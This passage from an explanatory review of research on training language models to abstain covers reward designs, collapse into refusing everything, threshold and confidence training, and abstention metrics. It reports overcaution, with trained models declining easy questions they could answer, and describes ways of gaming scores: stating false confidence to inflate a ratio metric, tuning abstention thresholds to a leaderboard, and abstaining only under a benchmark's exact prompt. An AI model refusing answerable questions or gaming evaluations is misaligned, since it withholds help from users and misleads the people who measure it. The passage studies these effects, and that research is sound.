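| Yes | Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

When the model answered without documents, the three-way reward reduced its right answers by 1.4 per hundred questions and its wrong answers by 28. If it had declined the same number of questions at random, it would have kept only about 26 right answers instead of 39. It clearly declined selectively, although the starting model may already have had the information needed to do so.

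On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four test sets, every method scored below the zero that refusing everything would earn, with or without documents.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, and concluded that zero gives the best balance. But their evaluation score also gives abstentions zero, so the result partly follows from how they measured it. If the evaluation gave half a point for an abstention, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with zero 49.2.

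### Collapse into refusing everything

Three-way rewards can also teach a model to stop answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how. Let v be the log-odds that the model answers a question and p the corresponding probability. With a penalty of k per wrong answer and a chance q of being right, training changes v in proportion to

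p(1 − p) × [q − k(1 − q) − β(v − v₀)].

The terms q − k(1 − q) are the expected reward for answering. The last term comes from the "KL penalty", a standard part of such training that is meant to keep the model close to its starting point v₀, with strength β. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries. As the model stops answering, it rarely produces a correct answer that training can reward, and the KL penalty's effect in restoring its old behaviour weakens at the same rate.

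If each question had its own v, the model would still learn to answer the questions it knows. But a model makes these decisions with shared parameters, so losses on hard questions can make it less likely to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues show that collapse in their mathematical model requires three things: answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited confidence signal, and the model must be able to abstain during training. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve would look like progress to a developer.

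The researchers reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, by training it on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to 0.8% or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%, so the losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

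In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, abstained for about 6,000 steps, and then partly recovered. Its median probability of answering returned to 100%, but the mean reached only 65%, so the model was still declining many questions it could answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, causes a separate problem once answers become rare. If a group of eight replies has seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer counts as −2.65 whether the penalty was one point or nine. A lone right answer among seven abstentions counts as +2.65. A developer who set a nine-point penalty to get a 90% threshold would in effect be training the model with a 50% threshold.

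Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on logic puzzles with different penalties. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, when it still declined more than 95% of the hard ones.

TruthRL's models didn't collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough that answering everything would gain points, especially with documents to consult. The untrained Llama model's positive score with documents fits this explanation, but its score without documents doesn't. The test questions may have been harder than the training ones, though. Che and colleagues also built their own mixtures of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They tested only one family of models, and forced a choice between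 answering and refusing at the first word.

The warning applies to AA-Omniscience. At launch, all but three models had Net Scores of zero or below. Training one of those lower-scoring models on similar questions, with the Net Score as the reward, could push it towards refusing everything.

### Better abstentions or better answers?

Zhang and colleagues tested what abstention training adds by comparing models before and after the training at the same attempt rate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with TruthRL's reward and tested them on three sets of factual questions. They also had each starting model answer every question, then released only its most confident answers, as many as the trained model had attempted. If one model makes fewer errors at the same attempt rate, it must be better at answering or at choosing which answers to withhold.

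The TruthRL models were no better at choosing which questions to decline than a consistency check on the starting model's answers. On average, the starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions they declined. When the researchers instead withheld the starting model's answers that varied most in meaning over repeated tries, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. When they used the average probability of the words in the answer, only 59.5% were wrong, so a comparison with that measure alone would have made abstention training look much more effective.

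The advantage of the TruthRL models came from answering better. For every hundred questions they attempted, training had corrected about five more answers than it had spoiled. This suggests a simpler method: train the model only to be accurate, then have a separate program withhold its least confident answers. Zhang and colleagues compared this with three kinds of abstention training. R-Tuning teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge, and UCPO is a variant of the three-way reward meant to prevent collapse. The table gives the share of attempted questions that each model got wrong, averaged over nine combinations of model and test set:

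| Abstention training | Model trained to abstain | Starting model, ranked answers | Accuracy-trained model, ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The ranking comes from a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The probe needs answers already marked right or wrong. Ranking the starting model's answers was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Against TruthRL, the accuracy-trained models had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average over three versions of the reward. But this advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. On the other two models, the method was 0.3 points worse.

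The separate program also makes it easy to change how often the model answers. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which put the break-even confidence at 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine settings, the attempt rate varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. On one test set, Llama attempted more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. By comparison, the invented model would answer 700 questions at the lowest of these thresholds and 300 at the highest.

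### Training on stated penalties and thresholds

Changing the penalty had a larger effect in the work by Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each one. On hard questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3.5-4B gave these results:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% |

Raising the penalty from zero to one point removed about five wrong answers per hundred questions and only about one right answer. Raising it from one point to ten removed another 3.5 wrong answers, but also about 25 right ones. The second increase is worthwhile only for someone who considers an error about seven times as bad as a missing answer.

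A single model that reads the penalty in its prompt would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one, choosing a penalty at random each time. It abstained only slightly more as the stated penalty rose, and it didn't match the models trained for a single penalty.

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance had less success with the same idea. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with a random threshold in each prompt and a matching penalty for wrong answers. The model made fewer errors as training went on, but it abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and often declined to answer even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

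Moon tried training OLMo 3 7B, one of the models that had responded poorly to thresholds in prompts, to answer only when its adjusted confidence exceeded the stated threshold. The training examples used only two thresholds above zero, 50% and 90%. Averaged over three runs, the trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold not used in training. At 75%, also not used in training, it answered 1% and scored about the same as a model that refused every question. It declined 94% to 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with adjusted confidence above 75%.

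Moon then trained a version on four thresholds, which did better. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and it almost never declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. At the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%, it earned net scores of 8.4 and 4.8 per hundred questions. The original model scored higher at 60%, with 7.9, when the threshold was applied outside the model. The new version also failed a test that Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at an unseen threshold matched the rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring one. It was a single run with 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

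Neither version had learned a general habit of abstaining. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the share of questions answered at a 75% threshold rose to 93% or more. A leaderboard that always uses the same prompt would not reveal this.

The model also seems to have learned which questions are hard in general, rather than which ones it could answer itself. It was no better at choosing which questions to answer than a policy based on other models' accuracy, or a copy trained on another model's confidence. A single run on Qwen2.5-7B was more encouraging. Training raised its net score at the unseen 75% threshold from −5.4 to 8.8, and training on its own confidence worked slightly better than training on another model's.

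### Training the stated confidence instead

After the disappointing result with stated thresholds, Wu and colleagues had the model answer every question and state its confidence. The reward was the payoff averaged over all thresholds, which equals one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. A separate program can then withhold any answer whose confidence is below the threshold a user chooses.

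Researchers at MIT had already used this combination of correctness and Brier score in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Che and colleagues recommend a similar approach because the model has no option to abstain during training, so it can't collapse into always abstaining. They give correctness twice the weight of the Brier score. With equal weights, as in RLCR, a model that is always wrong on a question and reports zero confidence has no incentive to improve.

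In their tests, the small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The researchers read the model's confidence from its internal state, so the tests don't show that the model could state it in words.

Training a model to state its confidence accurately doesn't always work better than training it to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR-style model on MATH and applied thresholds to its stated confidence. It did as well as their abstention-trained models when errors had no penalty, but worse at every penalty above zero, especially high ones. Zhang and colleagues got a better result with thresholds applied outside the model, but they used stronger measures of confidence than the model's stated confidence, and tested factual questions instead of mathematics.

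Wu and colleagues summarise their results with a figure that is easy to game. They total the right and wrong answers over all thresholds, divide the right by the wrong, and take the logarithm of how many times larger this ratio is than when the model answers everything. Their model gained 0.806 on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 0.207 for GPT-5. With natural logarithms, the invented model would gain 0.98 by stating its confidence honestly, but about 2.8 by stating 95% confidence on its ten surest questions and zero on the other 990. This trick does not work on the training reward, which is highest when a model states its confidence honestly.

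### When should a model have abstained?

A net score can be computed from an answer key alone. Methods in some training papers instead grade the decision to abstain, which requires knowing when abstaining was right.

AbstentionBench, as Pan and colleagues describe it, uses questions that a model should decline whatever it knows, such as those with unknown answers, false premises or missing context. Abstention recall is the share of these that the model declines. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on such questions, and abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a fraction u of the test questions should be declined, a model that refuses everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of u, so its F1 is

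2u / (1 + u).

A model that abstains on every question scores 67% when half the questions are unanswerable. Pan and colleagues report an average of 72.5% for a TruthRL model, which blanket abstention would match on a set where 57% of the questions are unanswerable. Evaluators need to report accuracy alongside this score to expose a model that refuses everything.

Abstention F1 also gives a model no credit for abstaining when it doesn't know an obscure fact. Every question put to the hypothetical model has an answer, so each abstention would count as a mistake, even on the 300 questions where the model has only a 10% chance of being right. The score therefore can't measure how well training has taught a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Pan and colleagues train on answerable questions and test on AbstentionBench, where their modified reward beats TruthRL's on only 17 of 31 datasets.

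An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, define the right decision by what the model knew before training. If the original model answered a question correctly, the trained one should answer it. If the original was wrong, the trained one should abstain. They count:

- N₁, N₂ and N₃: questions the original got right, which the trained model now gets right, gets wrong or declines;
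- N₄ and N₅: questions the original got wrong, which the trained model still gets wrong or now declines.

From these they calculate an F1 for answering and one for abstaining:

F_ans = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

F_abs = 2N₅ / (N₃ + N₄ + 2N₅)

Their reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two. If the invented model's original version answers everything and training changes only which answers it withholds, the scores are:

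| Policy | F1 for answering | F1 for abstaining | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer above 30% confidence | 81.8% | 70.6% | 75.8% |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 82.1% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 68.3% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 63.5% | 0% |

A model that refuses every question scores zero on the harmonic mean, although it would score 63.5% on the F1 for abstaining alone. But a model that answers every question also scores zero, even if it is right 99% of the time.

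The score also penalizes a model for learning new answers. An and Xu define no count for questions that the original model got wrong and the trained one gets right. Suppose the invented model, under the 50% policy, learns to correctly answer 100 questions it used to decline. N₅ falls from 390 to 290, and reliability drops from 81.5% to 78.8%.

This may have affected their own comparison. On the dataset they used for training, their method raised Llama 3's accuracy from 48.8% to 59.4%, while R-Tuning lowered it to 40.5%. Yet R-Tuning had the higher reliability score, 79.0% against 74.3%. The score also can't rank models on a leaderboard, because it compares each one with a different original model.

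### Tuning without training

A developer who has a confidence estimate for each answer can raise a score without training the model. The developer runs the model on public benchmark questions, calculates the score at each possible threshold, and keeps the best one. This doesn't require many questions. In a set of 300, the invented model would have about 60 questions at 40% confidence. At a one-point penalty, answering them loses points on average, and there is only about a 4% chance that the model would get more of them right than wrong, which would mislead the developer.

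Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991 between public and private scores on AA-Omniscience version 1.1, which is good evidence that models in general haven't memorized the public questions. If some had, their public scores would be higher than their private scores predict. But the correlation also suggests that an abstention threshold fitted to the public questions would work about as well on the private ones. Keeping most of the questions secret therefore makes it harder to memorize answers, but doesn't stop developers from tuning a threshold to the scoring rule.

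The correlation also can't rule out that some models were tuned to the public questions. If the 86 scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.991 means they typically fall about four points from the trend. One developer could gain that much on the public questions without standing out.

Whether fitting a threshold is gaming depends on the score. For the Net Score, the best threshold is the one at which an answer is 50% likely to be right, so fitting it only corrects the model's overconfidence, at least on questions like those in the benchmark. A model gets its best hallucination rate when the threshold is so high that it never answers.

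Developers can also gain by submitting several settings of one model. The invented model would get its best accuracy by answering everything, its best Net Score by using the 50% policy, and its best hallucination rate by refusing everything. If a leaderboard listed all three settings, the developer could advertise all three results, even though no single setting achieves them all. The developer can also benefit from luck. If five equally good settings each have an independent random error of one point, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average. A leaderboard can prevent both by requiring the developer to name one setting in advance and use it for every metric.

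### Has anyone done this deliberately?

There appears to be no documented case of a developer changing how often a model abstains in order to climb a leaderboard. The closest is MiniCPM5-1B, which ranked first on hallucination rate, but its developers chose not to advertise this, which suggests they weren't trying to exploit the ranking. The training papers do report scores that their models were trained to optimize, but they state this openly.

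Published counts can't prove such gaming, because a model that is simply cautious can produce the same counts. Better evidence would be a model that abstains under the leaderboard's exact prompt but guesses when the wording changes, as Moon's trained model did. Even that wouldn't prove intent, since Moon wasn't trying to produce this behavior.
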